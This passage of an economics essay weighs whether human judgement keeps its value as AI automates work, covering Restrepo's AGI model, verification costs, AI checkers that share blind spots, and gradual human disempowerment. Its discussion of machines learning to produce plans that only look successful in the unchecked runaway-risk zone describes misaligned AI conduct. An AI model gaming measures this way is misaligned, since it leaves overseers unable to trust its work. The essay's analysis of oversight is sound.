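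Leontief also thought that lower wages would only delay the change. A farmer who cut his horses' oats could put off buying a tractor for a while, but tractors kept improving and there was a limit to how little a horse could eat. Tractors still replaced horses even though the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930.

His comparison has a poor record as a forecast. He used it as early as 1966, and it seemed to be coming true in 1982, when American unemployment was above 10% and appeared to be rising with each business cycle. Since then, unemployment has generally stayed well below that level and median real wages have not fallen, as *Learning (more) from horse employment history* acknowledges. This counts against his timing, but people who predicted the end of the horse were also wrong for a very long time.

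### What people have that horses lacked

Leontief (1979) himself saw one large difference, writing in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. He wanted governments to shorten working hours and top up family incomes through taxes and benefits. In the 1983 chapter, he joked that if horses had had the vote, Congress might have kept 20 million unemployed horses at pasture and charged it to the military budget.

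Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can also own the machines that replace them. A worker with shares in the firm that automates her job loses her wage but receives dividends. This is little help to someone who has no shares.

People are also customers, so they can insist on buying from other people. Most of the jobs left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, specifically require a horse. In the podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economist Seth Benzell gives a human equivalent. A Jewish tradition requires parents to redeem certain firstborn sons by paying five silver pieces to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. No machine is a kohen, however clever, though Benzell's co-host, Andrey Fradkin, could imagine a virtual one.

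These differences could keep people from sharing the fate of the horse, but they don't show that anyone will pay for human judgement. A voter with a state income, a shareholder and a kohen can live well in an economy where machines make better decisions than they do. Leontief thought creative imagination was the only faculty machines couldn't replace, and he added that the public values it only in a few outstanding individuals.

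### Bargaining power and the Turing Trap

Leontief relied on the vote to protect people once the market no longer needed them. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that the vote will protect them. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can imitate a person so well that nobody can tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson worries that if machines succeed at imitating people, most people will have no way to improve their position.

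His argument starts from the claim that much of what a person knows is inalienable, meaning that nobody else can own it or take it over. For example, a foreman who alone knows how to run a temperamental kiln can ask for good pay and a say in how the works are run, because the owner needs him. If the owner records his adjustments for a year and trains a program on them, the firm owns the knowledge and can copy it to every kiln it has. The foreman then loses both. Across a whole economy, power stayed dispersed because knowledge was spread among millions of people. When machines hold that knowledge, a few owners can concentrate power, though they don't have to.

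A fully automated economy could still share its output widely, but the people living on that share would have little power to resist a cut. Brynjolfsson compares this with free trade, which economists recommended on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers. The winners gained power and then did not compensate them.

He thinks the incentives already favour replacing people too much. In 2021 the top American federal tax rate was 37% on income from labour and 20% on long-term capital gains, so a firm that earns its profits without workers generates less tax than one that earns the same profits with them. He would correct such incentives without slowing the technology, so that more of it helps people do new things. He imagines machines that automated every job in ancient Greece, which would have given the Greeks endless leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern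 medicine.

This is a good argument for building tools that extend human abilities, as long as people with machines can do things that machines can't do alone. It stops being convincing if machines can also invent the medicine.

### An economy in which machines can do all the work

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won’t be Missed* (2025) works out what would happen then, starting from two premises. The first is that a finite amount of compute, or computing capacity, will eventually be enough to do each kind of paid work. Restrepo calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second is that total compute will grow without bound.

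The premise about work is only that machines could do every job, and some jobs may never be worth the compute. For physical jobs, Restrepo counts energy as well as computing capacity, and assumes that computers can control whatever machinery they need. He also includes work that seems to need a human touch. He argues that, with enough compute, an AI therapist that knew its patient perfectly, never tired and was always available might make up for not being human.

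In the model, the amount of any kind of work done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute firms assign to it, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. If matching an hour of a planner's work takes 1,000 units of compute, then five hours from people and 2,000 units of compute add up to seven hours of planning. Machine judgement is therefore as good as human judgement by assumption, once someone pays for enough compute. The machines also need no human guidance, so the model can't tell us whether people will keep control of them.

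#### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. He suggests that bottleneck work may include producing energy, advancing science, logistics and decision making. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both the amount of it and the value of an extra unit stay within bounds. His possible examples include crafts, hospitality, design and judicial work.

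So human judgement appears in both groups. He offers the lists only as illustrations and says the boundary will depend on what people want in the future. Judicial work could easily change groups. If a growing economy kept producing more contract disputes than the courts could handle, judging would be a bottleneck.

The definition of a bottleneck includes some tasks that other tasks can replace fairly well. Benzell suggests that work is supplementary whenever the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above 1, but two equally important tasks with an elasticity of 2 are a counterexample. In the standard formula, an extra unit of one task is worth the square root of the ratio of total output to the amount of that task done. If people keep supplying 1 unit of the task, an extra unit is worth 100 when output reaches 10,000 and 1,000 when output reaches a million. Its value keeps rising as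 output grows, so the task is a bottleneck. Work is supplementary only if people can have enough of it, meaning that they will not pay ever more for another unit however rich they become.

#### Why machines take over every bottleneck

Suppose only people plan deliveries, while machines do everything else. The number of planners is limited but the number of machines is not, so goods pile up waiting for somebody to decide where to send them. Each extra hour of planning becomes more valuable. In the weak-links model, this scarcity makes the remaining human work pay so well.

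In Restrepo's model, there is also a ceiling on what people can earn. Suppose 1,000 units of compute can match an hour of planning, and each unit would earn a dollar elsewhere. While an extra hour of planning is worth 100 dollars, firms leave it to people. Once it is worth more than 1,000 dollars, they assign compute to it. Then no planner can earn more than 1,000 dollars an hour, because a firm can get the same work from a machine at that price. The value of bottleneck work keeps rising until somebody supplies more of it, so firms eventually assign compute to every bottleneck. People may still plan deliveries, but the economy no longer depends on their doing so.

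The same reasoning applies to research, including the choice of which hypothesis to test. When Restrepo assumes that compute can do scientific work, output grows faster than compute, because some of the compute goes into finding better methods. If compute grew by 10% a year, output might grow by 15%, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth then stays at that rate instead of accelerating.

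### Why comparative advantage doesn't prevent this

Many economists expect people to keep useful work because of comparative advantage. Someone who is worse than a machine at every task is still at less of a disadvantage in some than in others, and can take those over to free the machine for the rest. Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued in 2015 that, for this reason, most workers would still have useful tasks in a much more automated economy.

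*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses the example of a farm to test the argument. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing because it gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10.

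The farmer has 3 acres to plough each day and can sell any spare haulage. If the tractor works alone, it ploughs for three-fifths of the day and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor hauls 30, so the horse adds 10 ton-miles, as comparative advantage predicts. If haulage sells for 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds a dollar a day. But if it costs a dollar and a half a day to keep, the farmer gets rid of it. Even in its best use, a horse's work can be worth less than its upkeep.

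Restrepo argues that the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage does not reserve any kind of work, such as judgement, for people. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialize. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. Here the machines are the large country. People can't produce enough decisions for both, so the machines make their own, and people who sell decisions have to accept the machines' price.

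### Positive wages and a vanishing share

Restrepo's model still gives people a positive wage. A worker in a fully automated line of work earns

wage = A × C,

where A is the output that one more unit of compute would produce, and C is the compute needed to match the worker in the most compute-hungry task she can do. She saves the economy that much compute, much as the horse saved the farmer a fifth of a tractor's day. Judgement that is hard to replicate therefore pays better than judgement that is easy to replicate. A worker in supplementary work that machines leave alone earns less than her own A × C, since at any higher wage a machine would be worth using. If human judges keep their jobs in this economy, it will be because they are cheap.

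Restrepo goes further and argues that total wages will be at least as high as before AGI, so the average worker will be no worse off. Suppose a thousand workers, with a representative mix of skills, produced and earned 50 million dollars a year in the old economy. They could move to a zone without AGI, work as they used to and produce 50 million again. If the new economy paid them only 40 million, their departure would raise total output by 10 million. But in Restrepo's model, work is allocated competitively so that no move can raise output, which means the new economy must pay them at least 50 million. Some individuals may still earn less, because the argument covers only the group's total wages.

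Although wages hold up, labour's share of income falls towards zero. The share can't exceed

H/(Q + H),

where H is the compute that would replicate everyone's work and Q is all the compute the economy has. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. With 8 billion people and the higher figure, H is 8 × 10²⁷. If total compute reached 10³⁰, labour's share could be at most about 0.8%.

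| Total compute (operations a second) | Highest possible labour share, at 10¹⁸ per person | Highest possible labour share, at 10¹⁶ per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (Restrepo's figure for today) | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10²⁷ | 89% | 7% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.8% | 0.008% |

The limit has no effect at today's level of compute, because human brains together perform far more operations than all computers. When compute reaches 10³⁰, the limit is severe, but it doesn't lower anyone's wage. If compute then grew tenfold, labour's share of income would drop from 0.8% to about 0.08%, wages would stay roughly the same, and nearly all the extra income would go to the owners of compute.

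How automation affects wages along the way depends on what limits it. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least. Total wages rise throughout, although workers in some occupations can see their pay fall for a while as they move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each advance affects workers suddenly. An expert with one remaining task that machines can't do may earn a large premium for being scarce, then lose it as soon as an algorithm can do that task. High pay for judgement could therefore mean only that nobody has yet found a way to automate it.

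### How far the premises hold

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace every kind of work. Sports spectators, for example, pay partly to see human struggle, which computing can't supply. But the three economists think growth may not need machines that can do everything. If machines can do enough tasks to keep output growing, most of Restrepo's conclusions still hold.

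Labour's share of income might not fall, or at least not to zero. As people become richer, they spend more of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment. If they also insist that other people provide these services, spending on human work could grow as fast as the economy. But this demand would protect the value of human judgement only where customers want a person to make the decision. A patient who wants a human doctor at the bedside may still be happy for a machine to choose the treatment.

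The premise about compute is more doubtful in the near term. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that rate, going from 10²¹, his figure for today, to 10³⁰ would take about 80 years. Thompson and colleagues warn that progress may slow. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. A billionfold improvement would take about 50 years at the earlier rate and more than 500 at the later one. These figures are old, and AI chips have kept improving for longer. Companies can also buy more chips, but without further efficiency gains, costs would rise in proportion to compute. If growth stopped at 10²⁷, a million times today's figure, labour could still receive up to 89% of income.

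That reassurance depends on how much compute it takes to match a person. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. If an algorithm could match a person with a hundredth of the compute, the right-hand column of the table would apply instead of the middle one, and the limit at 10²⁷ would be 7%. So slow progress in chips protects workers only if algorithms also improve slowly.

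Even when a machine can do a task, using it may cost too much. Another study cited by Thompson and colleagues estimates that employing people will remain cost-effective for decades in computer vision tasks that could already be automated, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

#### Whether workers would really be better off

Restrepo's claim about wages looks weaker than his result about labour's share, because it rests on comparing an AGI economy with one that has no compute. Thompson and colleagues point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and that automating the rest may not help workers, whose pay has tended to fall when machines took over their most expert tasks.

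The promise also assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. Benzell objects that people who leave for the zone without AGI will need wood, land and other materials, which the machines may use up first. Horses had this problem. A farm without tractors would have grown as much as ever, but the horses owned no land, and the farmers who did could earn more by ploughing it with machines. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined total of wages and returns to such resources would still rise, and that people own the resources, but a worker who owns none could still lose.

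Tools can be scarce in the same way. In a reply to readers, *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketches a model in which investors choose between equipment for human workers and machines that need no workers. As the machines improve, investors shift money to them, leaving workers with less equipment. Under the usual assumption that capital earns a third of income in human production, wages avoid falling only if the technology that helps workers improves at least a third as fast as the machines. If that technology improves by 2% a year and the machines by 10%, wages fall by about 2% a year.

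Benzell still thinks there is about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are now, and Fradkin puts it nearer 80%. Benzell also thinks it more than 90% likely that labour's share of income will fall very far by then, perhaps from 60% to between 5% and 20%, but less than 10% likely that it will fall below 1%. Both said the paper had hardly changed their minds.

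Thompson and colleagues raise a further, political problem. Restrepo assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add, but the owners of AI may be able to pay them less if they become rich enough to dominate politics. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from compute through a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land. Either policy would have to pass while the people who need it still have enough power to get it through, and Brynjolfsson expects them to lose that power.

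## The view that people become supervisors of machines

In Restrepo's model, nobody has to explain a job to a machine or check the result. This is hard to believe, because people who hire a builder have to do both. A third view is that machines will do most of the work, but people will tell them what to do and check the results. Writers who hold this view disagree about whether this arrangement can last.

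### Specification and control

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor think human judgement can keep its value. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity is. It may transform the economy, but over decades, because firms have to reorganize their work around it. They expect people and organizations to stay in control in the meantime, and controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

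Narayanan and Kapoor expect mental work to change much as manual work has. Before the Industrial Revolution most jobs involved manual labour, whereas factory workers today monitor assembly lines, program robots, manage quality checks and deal with breakdowns. They also expect people to spend more time on specification, which means stating exactly what they want. An instruction such as "Run the mill at a profit" leaves most of that work undone. They note that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much of the total effort specification takes.

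In May 2026, Google reported that a few dozen AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. But Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) pointed out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google didn't say how many attempts the prompt took, so outsiders can't tell how much of the achievement came from the specification.

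Narayanan and Kapoor's case for people staying in charge rests partly on comparing AI with a person who uses AI, rather than with a person working unaided. In chess, the person adds almost nothing to the machine, because speed matters so much. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real jobs are like chess. Where a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

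Narayanan and Kapoor also think control rarely requires a person to approve every action. Requiring such approval, the strict form of a human in the loop, loses most of the benefit of automation. The person either approves actions without checking them or loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as audits, alarms that alert a person when something unusual happens, limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can reverse. Suppose a purchasing agent can spend at most 500 pounds a day, can't change that limit, and places orders that anyone can cancel within 24 hours. One clerk could oversee 100 such agents without approving any orders. If they all failed for a day and she cancelled nothing, the loss would be at most 50,000 pounds.

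Finally, firms have reasons to keep control. Badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and regulators can step in where a firm's mistakes mostly hurt other people, as they did with steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry in safety. Its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety helped cause these failures, though a handful of companies is too few to prove it.

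Even if all this is right, supervision can become a larger share of human work while the total amount of human work shrinks. Suppose a firm goes from 100 employees, 10 of whom supervise machines, to 20 employees, 15 of whom do. Supervision has grown from 10% of its jobs to 75%, but the firm has gained only five supervisors and employs 80 fewer people overall. The shift also hasn't gone far yet. Margondai, Rader and colleagues reviewed the research in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) and found a move towards specification, checking and oversight in experiments, but barely any sign of it in labour-market data.

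Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position slightly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself in a runaway loop, which he is not very worried about. The 2025 essay described unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents, but by May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that there was mounting evidence of agents working for very long periods, with little or no help, on certain kinds of task. This is compatible with slow adoption, but it changes the supervisor's job, because an agent that works alone for a week produces a week's work for somebody to check.

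### Two cost curves

In a much less comfortable version of the view, people may not be able to afford to check the machines' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls quickly while the cost of verifying the result does not.

They write the cost of automating a task as

cost to automate = H/(C × K),

where H measures how hard it is to capture the task in data, C is compute, and K is the stock of recorded knowledge, public and private. Both C and K keep growing, so this cost keeps falling. The cost of verification is

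cost to verify = w × t/S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before a mistake comes to light, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a new company may take years to reveal itself. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out.

If an expert earns 100 pounds a day and has an S of 10, verifying a task costs 10 pounds when mistakes come to light after one day, 400 pounds when they take 40 days, and 10,000 pounds when they take 1,000 days. A firm willing to spend up to 500 pounds on checking will check the first two tasks but not the third. Suppose a person would charge 100 pounds to do the third task and automating it costs 600 pounds. Ten times as much compute reduces the cost of automation to 60 pounds, so the firm gives the task to a machine, although checking the machine's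 work still costs 10,000 pounds.

Hiring a more experienced expert may not make checking cheaper, because wages can rise faster than experience. If an expert with twice the experience takes half as long for each check but earns 2.8 times the wage, each check costs 1.4 times as much.

This formula is weakest in assuming that checking costs more when faults take longer to appear. A surveyor who approves a house doesn't stand beside it for the next ten years, so it is unclear why slow faults should make her check more expensive. Catalini and colleagues reply that she is liable throughout that time, and that the client pays her to carry the risk. This is reasonable, but an insurer can spread such risks over thousands of houses for far less than a surveyor's full wage. The cost of checking probably does rise with the delay, though not necessarily in proportion to it.

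#### Four zones

The two costs divide tasks into four zones, depending on whether a machine is cheaper than a person and whether checking its work fits the budget.

| Zone | Automation | Verification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Proving a theorem: a mathematician can check each step without knowing how the machine found the proof |
| Runaway risk | Cheap | Too expensive | Planning a company's strategy: good quarterly figures can hide a mistake for years |
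| Human artisan | Expensive | Affordable | Mending a slate roof: the next storm shows whether it leaks |
| Pure tacit | Expensive | Too expensive | Bringing up a child: parents wait decades for the result and can't be sure what caused it |

More compute moves tasks from the lower two zones into the upper two. Mending a roof joins proving a theorem in the same zone once a robot can do it cheaply. But tasks in the pure tacit zone move into the runaway risk zone, where machines do work that is too expensive to check. Such work isn't necessarily bad, but a machine can learn to produce whatever looks like success in the short run, such as a persuasive plan, and its owner won't find out for years whether the plan was any good.

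Catalini and colleagues summarize the danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This gap can understate how much work goes unchecked. Suppose machines can cheaply do 70% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, but only 40% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is 20%, yet machines do 30% of all tasks unchecked. The other 10% that people can afford to check are tasks they still do themselves, such as roof-mending. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the runaway risk zone is what matters.

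#### Why a firm would skip the check

A firm can gain by giving such tasks to an agent and paying for checks, rather than leaving them to people. Suppose an agent saves a firm 40 pounds on each job, but in one job out of 50 it makes a mistake that does 2,000 pounds' worth of damage. The damage averages 40 pounds a job, which cancels the saving. If a check that catches every such mistake costs 30 pounds a job, the firm still saves 10 pounds a job.

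If the firm checks, it keeps 10 pounds of the 40 it saved on each job. If it doesn't check and has to pay for all the damage, it keeps nothing. But if customers and strangers bear three-quarters of the damage, the firm pays only 10 pounds and keeps 30. It then makes more by skipping the check, even though the firm, customers and strangers together end up 10 pounds worse off. In this example, the firm will check only if it has to bear more than three-quarters of the damage.

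The temptation is stronger when mistakes take time to appear, because the manager may have moved on by then. Competition also strengthens it. Buyers won't pay extra for checking if they can't tell which work has been checked, so the careful firm has to match its rival's price. Catalini and colleagues add that checking has some features of a public good. A firm that develops a better test for faulty code bears the whole cost, while other firms get much of the benefit.

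They therefore expect experts to keep well-paid checking jobs where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Elsewhere, they expect firms to check samples of the work or nothing at all. The value of human judgement would then depend as much on who pays for mistakes as on how good the judgement is.

#### Fewer people who can check

So far, the supply of experience has been fixed. Catalini and colleagues argue that automation reduces it in two ways.

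People learn to check work largely by doing it. A junior lawyer who drafts 100 dull contracts finds out how contracts go wrong, and when a machine does the drafting, she doesn't. In the simplest version of the model, experience eventually settles at

S = (T + P)/d,

where T is the time people spend on work that machines could do, P is the time they spend on practice for its own sake, and d is the fraction of experience that disappears each year as people retire or forget. Suppose a profession gains 50 units of experience a year from ordinary work and loses 10% of its stock. Its experience settles at 500. If automation cuts the yearly gain to 20, the stock drifts down towards 200, and checking eventually costs two and a half times as much. The decline is slow, with 310 units still left after ten years, so firms may not notice until they need checkers whom nobody trained. Some data on the hiring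 of young workers fit this account.

The profession could make up the difference with 30 units of practice a year. Pilots already train in simulators, and AI could generate as many realistic cases as lawyers and doctors need. But employers used to get useful work from trainees, whereas someone has to pay for practice. Catalini and colleagues also argue that if a simulation captures a task perfectly, a machine can learn the task from it too, so practice can bring people up to the limit of current knowledge but not beyond it.

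Automation also reduces the value of the experts who remain. When a senior lawyer corrects a contract drafted by a machine, her firm can store the correction and use it to train the next machine. She is worse off than Brynjolfsson's kiln foreman because her checking trains the machine to work without her. She could refuse, but another lawyer with much the same knowledge will take the fee. Each lawyer therefore gains by selling her knowledge, even though lawyers as a group would be better off withholding it.

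The second argument is less certain than the first, because good records also make checking easier. An archive of past failures can help a checker spot in a day a problem that once took a year to appear. Catalini and colleagues accept this and recommend that companies build such archives. They also describe how corrections speed up automation, but leave this effect out of their core model. We therefore can't tell from the model whether it is larger or smaller than the benefit to checkers.

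### Judgement or verification?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also expect people to keep the scarce part of the work, but they think that part is judgement. They see machines as having a lasting disadvantage because someone has to specify a machine's judgement in advance. Catalini and colleagues think this disadvantage will shrink, because agents that learn as they go can look for opportunities themselves and may soon be able to work out the best action by simulating what would happen.

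Catalini and colleagues argue that the time to check machines' work remains scarce. An editor who recognizes a good article as soon as she reads it can check what one machine writes, but she doesn't have time to check what 100 machines write. Even excellent judgement may therefore not be enough to control them. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate more and check a smaller share of the work, whereas Agrawal and colleagues expect better tools to make full automation less attractive.

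The second account has a problem with how it defines verification. Once someone turns a check into a routine test that a machine can run, Catalini and colleagues count it as ordinary machine work instead of verification. Verification is then whatever checking machines can't yet do, so it is partly true by definition that only people can do it. The argument still has substance, but it depends on how much checking will stay in that category. If machines learn to do nearly all of it, the bottleneck that supports the whole view will nearly disappear.

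### Machines that check machines

In the model, a firm can replace an expert checker with a second AI system, at a cost that falls as compute grows. Catalini and colleagues warn against this because the two systems will tend to make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data. The firm will then see more checks and lower costs, and will trust the results more than it should.

Suppose an agent gets 10 jobs in 100 wrong. A checker that catches nine faults in ten, and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the other systems, leaves one faulty job. A second such checker leaves an average of 0.1. But suppose half of the faults come from a blind spot that all the systems share. The checkers miss those five and still catch nine in ten of the rest, so the first leaves 5.5 faulty jobs and the second leaves 5.05. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot can't bring the number below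 5.

There is some evidence that AI judges share errors. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites a study by Kohli of nine leading language models acting as judges. On the tasks tested, their nine verdicts together carried about as much information as two independent ones. This figure is useful because Catalini and colleagues only assume that shared errors are a large problem, but it comes from one set of tasks.

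But a checker that shares some of the agent's errors is still useful if it cuts the faults in every 100 jobs from 10 to 5.5. Human experts also share blind spots, since they went to the same schools and read the same books. So shared errors are a reason to trust machine checks less, not to reject them. The danger is greatest when a firm doesn't allow for those errors. Suppose it used to trust the agent with 1,000 jobs and, reassured by the checker, now trusts it with 10,000. Each job is less likely to be faulty, but the number of faulty jobs that reach customers rises from 100 to 550.

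Firms can also choose checks that are less likely to share the agent's mistakes. A program that checks each step of a formal proof doesn't depend on how the prover learned mathematics, and running code shows whether it crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more reliable systems to oversee more capable ones. These methods work best when someone can say exactly what counts as correct, so they help most with tasks that were already fairly easy to check.

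Hill suggests that if machine checking became very cheap, a company that used to inspect a tenth of its transactions might inspect all of them, and test each proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. He distinguishes this evaluation, which measures something against a criterion, from authorization, which is deciding that the grounds are good enough to commit the organization. A bank could have nine systems score every loan application without anyone asking whether the scores measured the right thing.

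Authorization is still a separate step when evaluation takes little effort, but a person doesn't have to do it. A bank could let software approve any loan that scores above 80. Authorization stays with people only if the bank's owners want it to or the law requires it.

### Decisions that the law reserves for people

The law can require human oversight however good machines become. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who should get credit, so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. She must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or miss its errors despite contrary evidence.

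Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so it is closer to the control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend than to a strict human-in-the-loop rule. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Overseers may not be able to do what the article expects of them.

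The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it a week beforehand. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

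California has taken a narrower approach with its 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. Any such rule has an obvious weakness, because a person can take part in every decision while the software still makes nearly all of them. Suppose software recommends 40 dismissals and a manager has two hours to review them. Three minutes each is enough time to sign a form, but not to find out whether the software confused a worker's sick leave with absence. To ensure that she judges each case rather than just signing the form, the law would also have to give her time, evidence and the freedom to disagree.

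What a rule requires of human supervisors also affects the market value of their judgement. A rule that requires careful investigation creates work for people who can investigate. If only a signature is needed, almost any manager can do the work in three minutes, so it will pay little, and the manager will be there mainly to take the blame.

Liability instead makes the firm pay for damage and lets it choose how to prevent that damage. In the earlier example, a firm that pays for all the damage will buy the check even if no law requires it. Catalini and colleagues expect strict liability and compulsory insurance to create demand for verification this way, and think some software companies will sell guaranteed results instead of programs. But the firm may choose a machine to do the checking, so liability protects the public more reliably than it protects the jobs of human checkers.

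It also works badly for some of the tasks that most need it. Like a checker, a court has to wait for the damage to appear, and it must then trace the damage to its cause. This is easy enough when a car hits a pedestrian, but much harder when a company declines slowly after ten years of plausible machine-made plans. By then, the firm that sold the plans may no longer exist.

### Losing control without anyone intending it

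Laws help only as long as governments want to make and enforce them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason why governments may stop wanting to. They argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so people can withhold something these institutions need, as well as vote and complain. As AI takes over people's work, institutions lose a reason to take notice of them, even if nobody sets out to weaken people and no machine rebels.

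Suppose one freight company has a person review every quotation, which takes an hour, while a rival uses software that answers in a second but occasionally loses a little money on a bad price. Customers go to the rival. The owner of the first company may prefer to keep her reviewers, but she has to copy the rival or lose the business. Each decision makes sense for the company that makes it, but the result is an industry nobody chose, where people no longer set prices and few may remember how by the time anyone objects.

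Governments face the same pressure. A state depends less on its citizens' incomes if it collects most of its revenue from automated firms, and less on their cooperation if it runs its offices with software. A country that insists on human decisions may also fear falling behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues stress that these changes reinforce each other, since wealth buys influence over the rules that determine who becomes wealthy. Brynjolfsson expects workers to lose power to the owners of machines, but Kulveit and colleagues think that owners, like the freight company's, lose some control too.

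Their argument is about how institutions work, and it has no model or measurements to show how fast any of this would happen. The European Commission said the European rules were postponed because the technical standards weren't ready, and the rules may still take effect, so the delay isn't a clear example of what they describe. The argument also depends on AI becoming a good substitute for people in nearly everything, including overseeing AI. If people using AI continue to outperform AI alone, a firm that removes its people will lose business, and competition will protect human control.

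Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to become supervisors of machines. They regard competition to cut corners on safety as an old problem, which ends when regulators make firms pay for the harm they cause. Self-driving cars support their view, but cars are an unusually favourable case because a crash is sudden, public and fairly easy to trace. In the terms of Catalini and colleagues, mistakes come to light quickly. Regulators have much less evidence to act on when a hiring system or a corporate strategy is bad.

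Regulation also requires a government that must answer to the people being harmed. Steamboat owners faced such a government because their passengers included voters and the state needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the vote will protect people as well once the state no longer needs their work, taxes or military service.

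## Whether machines can acquire common sense

All three views depend on whether machines can acquire the common sense needed to fill the gaps in an instruction. If machines can, people will keep the work of filling those gaps only for some other reason, such as cost, the law or customers who want a person.

### Skills nobody can write down

Learning from examples lets a machine do tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, without anyone having to put that knowledge into words. To build a program that picks out ripe tomatoes, an engineer starts with a large formula that turns a photograph into a guess. The numbers in the formula are random at first. Training software compares the guess with a greengrocer's answer and changes each number slightly, in whichever direction makes the error smaller. It repeats this over thousands of photographs until the formula picks out ripe tomatoes, although neither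 the engineer nor the greengrocer can state the rule it follows.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper about a test of how well machines adapt to new situations, today's reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and there is an exact way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Nobody can label 1,000 corporate strategies as good or bad the way a greengrocer can label 1,000 tomatoes in a morning, because a strategy's results take years to appear and have many causes.

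If that is right, a skill is safest from automation when there are few examples to learn from and results are slow or disputed, even if the skill is easy to put into words. Much everyday common sense lacks this protection because people have written a great deal about everyday things such as wedding dresses and mouldy grain.

Learning from examples also makes the machine's limits hard to see. An engineer can work out what a governor will do at any speed by examining it, but she can't do the same with a system made of billions of trained numbers. She has to test the system and hope the tests resemble the work it will do.

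### The 2015 list

Machines have advanced in all three areas of human strength that McAfee and Brynjolfsson listed for Bernstein and Raman in 2015, but unevenly.

McAfee's examples of creativity included scientific breakthroughs, business ideas and gripping novels. In mathematics, at least, humans have lost their creative advantage. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. But mathematics has a huge written record, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line. Nobody can check a business idea or a novel that way, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that machines can produce good ones.

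Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models five standard tests of emotional understanding, with questions such as which response would best help an upset colleague. The models averaged about 81%, compared with 56% for people. This is a strong result for understanding situations described in writing, but McAfee's category also included coaching, motivating and leading, which take more than choosing the right answer from a list.

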